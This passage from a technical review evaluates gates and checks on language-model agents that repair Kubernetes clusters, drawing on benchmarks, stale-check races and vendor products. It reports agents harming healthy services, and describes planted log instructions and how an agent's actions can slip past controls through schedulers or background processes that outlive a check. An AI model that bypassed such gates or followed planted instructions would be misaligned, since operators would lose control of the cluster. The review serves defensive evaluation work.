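| Noisy neighbour | No controller; HPA; a placement policy; ARBITER without evictions | Evicting a pod within the disruption budget | 5 of 5 |
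| Noisy neighbour in Online Boutique | Nothing | Carrying out a repair | 3 of 3 |

None of these criteria requires users' requests to get faster. The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs rule out only true success rates below about 55% (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). Five of the 28 runs used a language model for planning, and the other 23 used fixed rules.

### Rolling back a bad image

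Each run had six minutes of traffic. The bad image was deployed after one minute, and a script would restore the good one four minutes later if nothing else had. The rule-based planner chose rollback every time. The new pods were ready an average of 79 seconds after the fault began for the CPU-heavy image and 80 seconds for the image that only waited.

With the waiting image, ARBITER kept throughput at 398 requests per second, more than twice the HPA's throughput. With the CPU-heavy image, the two had the same throughput, but the rollback removed the fault without needing the HPA's extra pods.

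The planner had an easy task, because its rule looks back 240 seconds and the bad image never stayed in place longer than that. No run included a harmless release just before an unrelated fault. In that situation, the rule would roll back a good image and the gate would allow the rollback.

The HPA is also a weak baseline because it cannot roll back anything. A short script that rolls back a release when a latency alert follows it would be a better one. Habibi and Leon-Garcia include a baseline of this kind in their released software but report no results for it.

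### Finding the service behind the delay

The second experiment put CPU pressure on the node running home-timeline, the service behind the web server. The rule-based planner and Sonnet each acted on home-timeline in all five of their runs. The HPA, which managed only the web server, never did.

| Condition | Median p99 latency |
|---|---|
| ARBITER with rules | 2.39 s |
| HPA | 3.12 s |
| ARBITER with Sonnet | 4.39 s |

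Sonnet's perfect score is hard to interpret because the semantic guard refused any proposal to add replicas or CPU to the web server. Habibi and Leon-Garcia do not report how many proposals the guard refused or whether Sonnet could try again after a refusal. If Sonnet had named the web server first and home-timeline second, the published result would look the same. The runs show that Sonnet and the guard together reached the right service, but not how often Sonnet would have done so alone.

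When Sonnet did the planning, reaching the right service did not make requests faster than under the HPA. Habibi and Leon-Garcia suggest that the longer delays come from the model call, which took about four seconds in the replays. They may, but they could also come from chance, since each condition had five runs, or from refused proposals followed by further calls.

The paper also does not report which action ARBITER took on home-timeline. The pressure came from the node, so a higher CPU limit may have done little, as in the replayed noisy-neighbour incident. The paper left out a condition with no controller because it would have had no target to judge. That makes sense for a test of targeting, but without that baseline nobody can tell whether any of the three conditions improved latency.

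### Evicting a pod in two phases

The noisy-neighbour experiment began with a single web server pod. Habibi and Leon-Garcia then started a program that used a lot of CPU on the same node. Evicting the pod at once would have moved the web server away from its neighbour, but users would have had no web server until the replacement started. ARBITER therefore evicts in two phases:

1. It waits until a spare web server pod is ready and the disruption budget allows one disruption. It can create the spare or use one that the HPA has already added.
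2. It evicts one pod through the Eviction API, so the API server checks the budget again.

Both conditions in the first phase are necessary. A budget with a maxUnavailable of 1 allows the eviction of a service's only pod, so only the wait for a spare keeps the service running. With a minAvailable of 2, one spare brings the number of healthy pods to two, so the budget allows 2 − 2 = 0 evictions and ARBITER has to wait for a third pod. If the namespace has no quota left, the spare never starts, so the wait blocks a good repair and the pod stays next to its noisy neighbour.

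All five runs completed both phases, but latency did not clearly improve. The load generator kept sending 800 requests per second even as the service fell behind, so waiting times grew very long. Median p99 latency was 112 seconds with the evictions, 103 with the HPA alone, 101 with a policy that spreads pods across nodes, 134 with ARBITER limited to other actions, and 136 with no controller. Throughput was also higher with the HPA, at 620 requests per second against 561.

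Habibi and Leon-Garcia claim no latency gain, and point out that their latency figures mix the period of pressure with the rest of the run. This could hide a benefit after the eviction. Comparing latency just before and just after each eviction would have shown whether there was one. It would also help to know where the replacement pods ran, since Kubernetes could have put one back on the crowded node.

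The experiment therefore shows that ARBITER can carry out an eviction without breaking the owner's rule. The comparison with the other conditions adds little because none of them evicts pods, so none could have succeeded by this criterion.

### What "executed" means in Online Boutique

To move ARBITER to Online Boutique, Habibi and Leon-Garcia changed only the settings for its namespace, latency target and list of permitted actions. They again injected a noisy neighbour. In all three runs ARBITER added 0.1 CPU to the shop's front end, and in one it also added 0.1 CPU to the currency service.

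This is good evidence that the software works with a second application, but poor evidence that the repairs were good. Habibi and Leon-Garcia themselves call adding CPU suboptimal for the replayed noisy neighbour. They do not report latency before and after the change, so the three permitted repairs counted as successes may well not have helped.

Another run shows that the gate does not require evidence of a problem for users. ARBITER's latency sampler recorded nothing during the four minutes of CPU pressure, yet ARBITER raised the web server's CPU 16 seconds after the pressure began, based on CPU use alone. The repair was reasonable here, but a pod can be busy without being slow, and the gate would have allowed the change in that case too.

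### No agent ran without the gate

These experiments compare ARBITER with controllers that can do less than it can. None of them gave Sonnet direct kubectl access to repair the same faults, so they don't measure how much harm an ungated agent would have done or how much of it the gate prevented.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia also report no case of the validator or the feasibility checks refusing a live plan. If every live plan was already acceptable when proposed, these checks had nothing to stop. A script gave the approvals, so no person could have stopped a plan either.

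The choice of models also limits the findings, since newer ones have replaced Sonnet 4.6. A stronger planner might propose fewer bad repairs, leaving the gate less to prevent. It might also find good repairs that ARBITER's four actions cannot express, in which case the gate would rule out more useful repairs.

### Ungated agents in SREGym

SREGym, from May 2026, lets agents run kubectl directly. The agents both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 27% to 61% of runs. A correct diagnosis helped, but the repair still failed in 11% to 32% of correctly diagnosed cases, depending on the agent and model.

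In some of the failures, an agent tried to repair a healthy part of the system. In one problem, a web front end lacked a required environment variable. Two of the agents never inspected the front end in any run. One of them instead raised a low memory limit on another service that was working, which left the fault in place.

Clark and colleagues do not count such changes as damage. After a repair, they check whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so an agent could restart five healthy services on its way to the right answer and still get full marks. Deletions made up 5% to 11% of the agents' commands that changed the cluster, but they do not report what the agents deleted or whether it did harm. They warn that a high score is not enough to show that an agent is safe to use in production.

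The benchmark also suggests which repairs a strict gate would prevent. Its faults include a missing environment variable, a wrong network port, an invalid database password and a connection timeout that is too short, and none of ARBITER's four actions can correct any of them. The same gate that would stop an agent from making a harmful password change would also stop it from fixing an invalid password.

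### Damage in SRE-Marathon

SRE-Marathon, from September 2026, is harsher and does measure damage. It gives each of about sixty faults up to three equal shares of credit:

score = 100 × (1 − d ÷ 2) × average of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

Here a is 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, b is 1 if it located the cause, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault while the fault was active. Each is 0 otherwise. Later steps earn credit only if the earlier ones succeeded. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point, which halves the score.

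The best score, 41.3, came almost entirely from the first two steps. The agent that earned it completed all three steps for one of 57 faults in one application and for none in the other two. The repair rate probably depends heavily on the number of faults. A simple agent repaired half of the faults when Tian and colleagues injected five, 18% when they injected ten, and under 1% in the full runs. The shorter runs also left each fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time.

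Most of the agents' actions targeted a service with a live fault but applied the wrong remedy. The simple agent directed 44 of its 46 actions at faults it never repaired. A check on the target, such as ARBITER's semantic guard, would have allowed these actions.

To measure harm to users, Tian and colleagues add up the traffic that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and compare it with a run of the same faults in which no agent acted:

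degradation level = degraded requests with the agent ÷ degraded requests with no agent

A level above 100% means users were worse off than if nobody had done anything. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model exceeded 100%, including the rule-based runbook at 111%, and the worst reached 150%.

These figures are noisy, so they may be less alarming than they look. One agent, ORBIT, never changed anything in the cluster, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 93% with one model and 99% with the other. Another agent had a level of 124%, which is a lot of harm for the five changes it made in three full runs. Each set of faults also had only one run without an agent. Several such runs would show how much the level varies by itself, and until then a level of 111% is weak evidence that an agent did harm.

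SRE-Marathon cannot show what a gate contributes either, because every method went through the same policy layer. The layer did have some effect. In one ten-minute period, the best-scoring agent tried to change the system an average of 5.3 times per turn, and only 1.8 of those attempts took effect. Tian and colleagues do not separate refused attempts from failed ones or say how many refused attempts would have been good repairs.

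### Checking repairs for side effects

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tests agents on 20 repair tasks in business applications and a workplace chat system, and counts side effects when deciding whether an agent passes. After the repair, latency, errors and throughput must stay within healthy limits for three minutes of fresh traffic. The repair must also survive a restart of the service or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted part of the system. An agent that clears a backlog by deleting the queued messages would fail.

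The best combination of agent and model passed 64.3% of the time, well above the repair rates in SRE-Marathon, though the agents had up to an hour for each task. Fu and colleagues also cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method 17.9%. *Incident-Arena* doesn't measure what harm wider permissions would have done, because all its agents worked with narrow ones.

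### Two comparisons with and without a gate

The study by Cai and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment. The same model faced the same faults with and without the gate, and the gate that reduced damage to healthy services also improved repairs:

| Condition | Faults repaired | Mean time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 64.0% | 59.6 s |
| Typed actions only | 78.0% | 52.6 s |
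| Full gate | 87.4% | 61.4 s |

If this holds up, a gate can improve safety without sacrificing repairs. It could help by stopping repairs that create new faults. In response to a memory leak, for example, the ungated model restarted the service, and the disruption spread to three others.

Cai and colleagues do not say who reviewed the actions that GuardedAct sent to people, how long the reviews took or how many good actions the reviewers rejected. A mean recovery time of about a minute leaves little time for a real engineer to review an action.

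Two of their results are also hard to reconcile. They report that removing the rollback-confidence threshold cut repairs by 14 to 20 percentage points. Yet with a very loose threshold, agents repaired 94% of the faults and only 5% of actions went to people. Removing the threshold would let only that last 5% through, which should not have made such a difference. The model, which they describe only as "GPT-4-level", was also well behind those in the other live tests.

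Outside Kubernetes, *RAIL Guard* (2026) compares agents that call software tools with and without checks on each call. Without checks, 10.6% of calls were unsafe, compared with 7.1% in the best condition, which is a modest improvement. The agents completed between 34% and 38% of their tasks in every condition, so the checks had little visible effect on task completion. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after a warning, it never switched to a different unsafe call. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few cases, agents could still be switching to another unsafe call up to about 9% of the time.

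### What a fair test would need

Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, argue that most claims about agents that operate Kubernetes cannot be proved wrong, because researchers rarely run a comparison with the agent, or the feature under test, switched off. They also want researchers to write down in advance what decision each result would lead to, and to run each condition 20 to 40 times per fault.

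One study tested whether an agent does better when it can look up reports of past incidents. An early analysis of production records put the benefit at 19%, but the agent had found relevant reports mainly for the kinds of incident it had already solved, so the analysis was comparing easy cases with hard ones. In a controlled test, the benefit was 3.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Estimates also changed with the number of runs. For one fault, the estimated effect on a score from 0 to 1 was +0.17 with three runs, +0.09 with 20 and −0.03 with 40. ARBITER's experiments had three or five runs per condition.

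Odmark and colleagues switched the reports on and off but left the agent's safety controls on throughout. The experiment that is still missing would do the reverse, with the same agent, model, faults and traffic in four conditions:

- **No agent**, repeated often enough to show how much the outcome varies by itself.
- **Direct access**, in which the agent runs kubectl with ordinary operator permissions.
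- **Typed actions only**, in which the agent must use the closed list but nothing else checks its proposals.
- **The full gate**, with the validator and feasibility checks switched on.

The third condition separates the effect of the list from the effect of the checks. In Cai and colleagues' results, the list alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, so without this condition the list's effect could be mistaken for the validator's.

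Some faults should tempt the agent into doing harm, such as a database near its connection limit, where each new replica makes things worse, or a log with a planted instruction. Others should need a larger repair than the gate's caps allow, such as three replicas when traffic suddenly triples. Some runs should have no fault, so that the right decision is to leave the system alone.

Three results matter, and each needs its own measurement:

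| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Degraded requests compared with the runs without an agent, plus lost data and damage to healthy services |
| Repair | Whether the fault is gone under fresh traffic and stays gone after a restart |
| False blocks | The share of safe, useful proposals that the gate refuses |

Fixing the fault and causing no new problem should be scored separately. Odmark and colleagues combine them in one score, with 30% for the fix and 20% for causing no new problem, so an agent that repairs one service by breaking another can still get 80%.

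False blocks are the hardest to measure because a refused action never runs, so its effect is unknown. In the typed-actions condition, the validator could record its decisions without enforcing them. Every proposal would then run, and researchers could compare each recorded refusal with the outcome. They would still need the full-gate condition, since an agent may propose something different after a real refusal.

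The number of runs depends on how common harm is. To detect a fall in the share of harmful runs from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 25% to 5% takes about 46 runs per condition, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430. Odmark and colleagues spent about five hours and $30 to $60 in model fees on 60 runs. At that rate, 430 runs would take a day and a half and cost $215 to $430, so expense does not explain why nobody has done this.

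Odmark and colleagues' software includes a simulated approver with an adjustable delay and refusal rate, which researchers could use to measure how much slow approval worsens an outage. The simulated approver can't test whether people notice a bad plan. That needs a separate test in which engineers review real plans with a few known bad ones among them, in a series long enough for approval fatigue to set in.

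## When the cluster changes between check and execution

A production cluster is busier than the clusters in the live tests. Autoscalers, engineers and other agents change it while an agent prepares its repair, so a condition that held when the gate checked it may no longer hold when the repair takes effect. Stale checks like this have also caused outages in automation that doesn't use language models.

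### How a check goes stale

Suppose an agent responds to rising traffic by requesting a fourth replica of the web server, and the executor carries out the request by setting the total number of replicas.

| Time | Event | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent reads that the web server has three replicas | 3 |
| 4 s | The model proposes four | 3 |
| 5 s | The validator allows one extra replica | 3 |
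| 20 s | The horizontal pod autoscaler raises the number to eight | 8 |
| 60 s | An engineer approves the plan | 8 |
| 61 s | The executor writes "four" | 4 |

Each step made sense given the information available, yet the repair removes half the pods during a surge. The autoscaler would probably add them back, but requests would be slow until the new pods were ready.

ARBITER is less exposed because it proposes adding one replica rather than setting a total, and its executor reads the current count just before making the change. This shortens the gap from a minute to a fraction of a second, but the count can still change between the executor's read and its write.

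If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average of r per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−r × g)

If changes that make a check stale occur once a minute on average, the chance of one occurring is about 6% during a four-second model call, 86% during a two-minute wait for approval, and under 0.1% during a 50-millisecond gap between a last check and the write. A check is therefore much more likely to go stale while waiting for a person than while waiting for the model. These odds do not apply to an attacker who can choose when to make a change.

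Security researchers call this flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in agents that handle office and banking tasks. In 56 of the 66 tasks in their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. One defence combined the check and the action into a single operation, with no model step in between, which cut the gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

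### Version numbers in Kubernetes

Every Kubernetes object has a resourceVersion, a string that changes whenever the stored object changes, so programs can use it to check whether their copy is current. Kubernetes' *API Concepts* explains that a program replacing a whole object sends back the version it read. If the object has changed since then, the API server rejects the write with code 409 (Conflict). If the executor in the example had sent the version from the agent's first read, the API server would have rejected the write at 61 seconds.

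ARBITER's executor sends patches, which contain only the part to change. The API server applies a patch to whatever version is current, unless the patch includes a version or a condition. One format, JSON Patch, allows conditions such as "set the replicas to four if the number is still three". For an image rollback, the condition could be that the Deployment still uses the slow image. If an engineer had released a corrected image in the meantime, the patch would fail and the correction would stay in place.

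A version check fails after any change to the object, while a condition fails only if a particular fact has changed. Kubernetes records the number of ready pods in the Deployment itself, so the Deployment's version changes each time a pod fails or recovers. A strict version check would therefore block many sound repairs during an incident.

Information can also be out of date when a program first reads it. A program can ask the API server for any available version of an object, which is faster, but the server may answer from an old cache. The API server refuses a conditional write based on an old copy, but a program that only compares a proposal with an old quota figure gets no warning that the figure is out of date.

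### Harmful and harmless changes in ShiftGuard

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different guards separate changes that make an action unsafe from changes that do not matter. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, has sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, granting a role and promoting a data snapshot to live use. Each operation has a written list of conditions. For example, a snapshot can be promoted only if it has passed validation and is not already live.

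The benchmark pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. Suppose an agent reads the snapshot at version 17. If validation then fails, the version becomes 18 and promotion is unsafe. If someone updates an audit field, the version also becomes 18, but promotion is still safe. Another kind of harmless change adds a note to the monitoring data and leaves the snapshot at version 17.

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models and kept them fixed so that every guard received the same ones. A fourth model supplied another 1,152. They replayed the proposals in a simulator and then on a PostgreSQL database, where a separate checker used the database's log to determine whether each write had been safe.

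In the main comparison of guards, a script always proposed the correct action, and a second program changed the data at the worst moment, between the check and the write. The comparison tested each guard on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 runs with no change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes (all runs) | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
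| Check first, write later | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Counter that any change advances | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version recorded by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions evaluated during the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Permission checked in another system first | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

The runtime is the software that carries out the agent's reads and writes, so in a gated design it is on the executor's side. No guard that refuses unsafe actions could complete every task here, because the right response to a harmful change is often to do nothing.

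The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose. Harmful changes made up 1,600 of the 3,520 runs (45.5%), and the check-first guard failed in all of them. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes because that share touched the object in question. The table therefore shows which changes each guard can tell apart, but not how often it would fail in production.

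In a second set of tests, up to sixteen programs changed the data at random times while agents paused before acting. Writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts. When agents checked after the pause, this fell to at most 0.2%, because the write followed the check within about a millisecond. A last-minute check like ARBITER's should prevent most accidental harm, though the forced changes show that it does not guarantee safety. The gap between check and write would also be longer in a cluster, where each request crosses a network.

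How often the version check wrongly blocked an attempt depended heavily on the share of changes that were harmless. With sixteen programs and a pause of 0.3 seconds, it wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version check and 77.8% with the conditions. An operator could estimate a cluster's share of harmless changes from the API server's audit log before choosing between the two methods.

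Database transactions and row locks also produced no unsafe writes or false blocks. They took about 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for the conditions, a negligible difference next to the time a model call takes. But Kubernetes has no transaction that covers several objects, so an executor cannot adopt them directly.

### Hazards outside the declared conditions

The perfect result for written conditions applies only to hazards that someone had listed. Zheng and colleagues also tested five that the conditions left out:

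- A new job begins to use a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a role expires.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot.
- Another program starts to replace the same password.
- Other work uses up the quota before the agent adds capacity.

All five changes got past the conditions in every trial. The version check stopped three of them because it detects any change to the record it covers, whatever the change means. The other two, the new job and the exhausted quota, were in other tables, so they got past the version check too. A Kubernetes repair has the same weakness, because the Deployment's version does not change when another team uses the last of the namespace's quota.

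Adding the missing condition may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues made the delete operation check for jobs that used the file. This worked if the job had already registered its use. It failed in all 100 trials in which the job was registering at that moment, because the database evaluated the condition on data from just before the registration. Deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. The Eviction API coordinates disruption budgets in a similar way, but a condition that an operator adds to one Deployment's patch cannot guard against a change to another object.

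Tests can also make an incomplete list of conditions look complete. When Zheng and colleagues removed the data-integrity condition, no unsafe writes got through, because the check for repeated actions caught the same cases. When they removed both, a quarter of the retries that followed a partly successful attempt got through. An engineer who saw only the first result might have deleted the data-integrity condition, which was needed as a backup.

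Version checks and conditions can work together. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system that records the conditions that justify each pending action. When a version changes, ATR rechecks the conditions that the change could affect. In one example, an agent plans to refund £80 under a limit of £100. ATR lets the refund go ahead if the limit falls to £90 but blocks it if the limit falls to £50. Other changes require the agent to plan again.

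Lyu and colleagues tested ATR on 15 cases, five of them about repairing cloud services. ATR produced the outcome its developers had specified every time, whereas a strict version check made the agent replan after every harmless change. The developers had written both the rules and the expected outcomes, so this confirms only that the code follows its rules. When they randomly left out 10% of the links between a critical fact and the action that depended on it, ATR allowed about 10% of unsafe actions. ATR can guard against such omissions by linking an action to everything the agent read and making the agent replan if any of it changes in a way no rule covers, but this would bring back some of the unnecessary replanning.

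### Version numbers and confidence from the model

A version check also depends on where the version number comes from. In ShiftGuard, each model wrote the version it expected into its proposal. In the replay, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard relied on that number, and none did when the runtime used its own record of what the model had been shown.

The leak arises by coincidence. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request. If a harmful change then moves the record from 17 to 18, the numbers match and the write goes through, even though it is based on the old reading.

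All the leaks in the main replay came from one of the three models, Phi-4-mini, which wrote a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and had an unsafe write rate of 14.7%. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, leaked only 1.1% and 0.1%. The leading commercial models would probably copy the version number reliably too, but an attacker who controls the model can make it write any number. The runtime can record the version with almost no overhead, so there is little reason to rely on the model for it.

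The models' confidence was even less useful. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen safe proposal had higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, counting ties as half. A perfect signal would score 1 on this measure, and random guessing would score 0.5. The six models scored between 0.40 and 0.57. In the main set, 87% of proposals came with confidence in the top tenth of the scale, although 39.3% would have been unsafe if executed without a check.

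The larger models did no better, and better training is unlikely to help. A model states its confidence before the other program makes its change, so the number cannot reflect that change. ARBITER's threshold of 0.85 or 0.95 therefore gives no protection against stale checks. Confidence might still indicate whether the diagnosis was right when the model made it, which ShiftGuard did not test.

### The wording of a refusal

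After a refusal, an agent must decide whether to retry. Zheng and colleagues gave four models different notices in 1,839 cases where retrying was always wrong because a harmful change had made the action unsafe.

| Notice to the agent | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
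| A condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed and the value found, with the current data | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the agent current data and telling it that a condition had failed. Saying which condition had failed reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the preset five-point threshold for a meaningful difference. Results varied widely between models. When given current data but not told that a condition had failed, Llama-3.2-3B still retried 86.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Qwen3-4B.

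The guard checks every retry, so retrying is not harmful in itself, but it wastes time during an outage and gives an incomplete guard another chance to miss something. Fewer retries are not always better, because an agent should try again after a false block. The experiment included no false blocks, and an agent that gave up after every refusal would have received the best possible score, 0%.

Kubernetes' own conflict message resembles the least effective notice. It says that the object has changed and that the program should apply its change to the latest version and try again. Retrying is reasonable for a program that updates a label, but risky for a repair that may no longer be justified. Many programs retry automatically by reading the new version and resending the same change with it. An executor that did this would pass every version check on the second attempt, so the check would no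 longer protect anything. The executor should instead return to the gate with the new state and tell the planner which fact has changed.

### Rechecking a Kubernetes repair

A repair depends on many facts, and different parts of the system check them at different times.

| Condition | Who checks it at or near the time of the change |
|---|---|
| The executor has permission | The API server, on every request |
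| The disruption budget allows the eviction | The API server, on the eviction request |
| The Deployment is as the agent saw it | The API server, if the request includes a version or condition |
| The quota has room for a new pod | ARBITER just before the change, then the API server when Kubernetes creates the pod |
| A node has room for the pod | The Kubernetes scheduler, once the pod exists |
| Repairs are permitted at this hour | ARBITER, just before the change |
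| The service is still slow | Nobody |
| This pod is still the cause | Nobody |

The database results only partly apply to Kubernetes. In PostgreSQL, an action was complete as soon as the database stored it, and most of the conditions concerned the same record. Changing a Deployment only starts a rollout, which may take minutes. During that time a node can fail or another team can use up the quota, so even a perfect check at the moment of writing can be out of date before the last pod starts.

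A smaller problem is that a delayed eviction can remove the wrong pod. Pods that a Deployment creates have partly random names, so a late request to evict one that is gone fails. But a database pod in a StatefulSet keeps its name when Kubernetes replaces it. If the old pod crashed before the plan ran, the eviction could remove its healthy replacement. The executor can prevent this by including the old pod's unique ID in the request as a condition.

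The diagnosis has no such condition. Suppose an agent proposes to evict a web server pod because another program is overloading its node, and that program finishes while the plan waits for approval. The disruption budget allows the eviction and ARBITER's other checks pass. Users gain nothing from the eviction, and the new pod starts with an empty cache. The API server could not have caught this, because it stores descriptions of objects and has no record of why requests were slow.

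*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls the general problem stale approval, where a person's decision stays in force after the facts behind it have changed. A system can either reserve what the approval depends on, such as part of a budget, or check again after the person decides. Reservation suits quotas, but nobody else can use the reserved capacity in the meantime. A diagnosis cannot be reserved, so the system has to check it again after the decision.

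ARBITER already collects the data for a check just before execution. After approval, it could measure latency and node load again and cancel the plan if either had returned to normal. This would stop repairs to services that had recovered, but would not correct a diagnosis that was wrong from the start. The measurement should cover a minute or so, because a service hovering around its 300-millisecond target might briefly look healthy, and the check would then block a good repair.

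Discarding plans after a fixed time would be easier to build but could block a correct repair. Habibi and Leon-Garcia's rule-based planner proposes a rollback only within 240 seconds of an image change. If plans expired after four minutes and the approver took five, ARBITER would discard the correct rollback, and the planner would not propose it again because the image change would be too old. Once a plan reaches a certain age, it would be safer to check again whether the slow image is still in place and requests are still slow.

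## Deployed products and incident reports

Several companies sell repair agents for Kubernetes or for the cloud services underneath it. Their gates differ mostly in how far a proposal can go before a person has to act.

### How five products gate a repair

New Relic's Kubernetes agent, now in public preview, leaves all changes to engineers. DQ Channels, a trade publication, reports that the agent runs more than 90 diagnostic checks on a cluster's events, logs and traces, then writes repair code for an engineer to review and run. Reviewing code takes more care than reviewing one of ARBITER's forms, because code can contain any command.

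Nirmata's Remediator edits the files that describe a cluster and never changes the live cluster directly. Many teams keep these files in a Git repository, and a tool such as Argo CD copies each accepted change into the cluster. According to Nirmata's *Introducing the Remediator Agent* (2026), the agent looks for objects that break the cluster's policies, edits the matching file and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews and merges. The team can reverse a bad change by restoring the old file. This process suits long-standing configuration faults better than urgent outages.

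Kubernaut, an open-source system, is the closest of the five to ARBITER. Its model chooses from a catalogue of workflows, which are repair procedures that operators have registered. Kubernaut's *Investigation Pipeline* describes two separate model sessions. The first investigates the fault with read-only tools. The second receives only seven fields from the investigation, including the cause, the target and a confidence score, and then picks a workflow. One field is a free-text analysis of up to 500 words, so a planted log line could still influence which workflow it picks.

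Kubernaut's fixed code then checks that the workflow exists and its parameters are valid. It fills in the target from an object it found in the cluster, so the model cannot invent a target, though it can still pick the wrong one. A proposal with confidence below 0.7 goes to a person, and the rest go to an approval policy. Under the documented rules, every production repair needs approval, while a repair elsewhere runs without it if the repair has a target. If the policy fails to load, Kubernaut asks for approval.

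These rules depend on how operators configure the system. According to Kubernaut, the standard installation includes no approval policy, so operators have to supply one. Operators also label production namespaces, and if they forget to label one, the system might repair it without approval.

Kubernaut limits repeated repairs, while ARBITER does not. By default, Kubernaut blocks further attempts after three ineffective ones in a row and sends operators a notification to investigate. It checks the service's health, alerts and metrics after each repair, which is a broader test than ARBITER's check of pod readiness.

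Its permissions are less strict. According to Kubernaut's *Security & RBAC*, the investigating agent has read-only access, but that access includes secrets, which Podala Narasimha would forbid. The account that many installations use to run workflows can delete pods directly and edit disruption budgets, so a badly written workflow could loosen the budget that should block it. Operators can prevent this by giving each workflow its own account with only the permissions it needs.

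AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, has been able to make changes since August 2026. It proposes an exact operation, a target and rollback steps, and AWS states that nothing runs until an operator approves. Operators give the agent a role that sets its maximum permissions. For each approved action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and its target, much like the single-use permissions in He and Yu's KedgeFlow. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains, and the agent will not delete resources even if an operator approves.

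Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this and found a false block. Takayama removed a firewall rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent planned to add a rule letting the traffic in, but the gate blocked that operation because it was not on AWS's list. In another test, the agent added a missing network route after approval, and the application recovered.

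AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes the agent's access to Kubernetes clusters as read-only. The agent may still change the network or machines a cluster runs on, where Kubernetes' own rules do not apply.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can have the most freedom. *Run Modes* explains that in Review mode a person approves each change to Azure infrastructure, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. The agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool supports, including one that runs kubectl inside a managed cluster. Microsoft states that only the permissions of the agent's identity constrain it. If the agent lacks a permission, Microsoft says an administrator can lend it their own for a single operation.

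| Product | What runs without approval | Who holds the credentials for a change | What the gate checks | What operators can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic's agent | Investigation | The engineer | An engineer reads the code | Depends on the code |
| Remediator | Investigation, opening pull requests | The tool that copies files to the cluster | A reviewer reads the change | The file change |
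| Kubernaut | Repairs outside production, under the documented rules | The workflow's account | Catalogue, parameters, confidence, approval policy, repeated failures | Depends on the workflow |
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigation | The agent, for one approved action | List of operations, ban on deletions, approval | Follows the proposed rollback steps |
| Azure SRE Agent | Reads, and in Autonomous mode also changes | The agent's identity | Permissions, and approval in Review mode | Depends on the command |

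Vendors publish little about how well their agents perform. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Komodor's co-founder says the company's agent can solve "something like 30% of the cases" alone. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it doesn't include a count of repairs that made an incident worse.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate protects a cluster only if changes have to pass through it. An agent runs as an ordinary program, so it can also write files, start other programs and open network connections. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths that an agent's action can take and compares eight arrangements of controls, including a gateway in front of the agent's tools, checks inside the agent program and checks in the operating system's kernel.

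By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every control outside the kernel. For example, an agent can hand a job to the system's scheduler, which runs it later, or start a background process that keeps working after the check has finished. Combining several of these controls does not help, because none of them is on those paths.

Toyoda and colleagues then measured real controls by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a language model, and comparing each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. The agent program's own permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight and stopped one, but it missed every tool call.

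The replay covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis is untested. An action counted as checked if the control made any decision about it, even a wrong one.

The danger a repair agent poses depends on what its unchecked actions can reach. If the agent's program holds no credential for changing the cluster, it cannot make changes even by bypassing the validator, unless it finds such a credential. Kubernaut's investigating agent nearly meets this condition, but it can read secrets, and some secrets contain credentials that allow changes.

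### How much freedom operators allow

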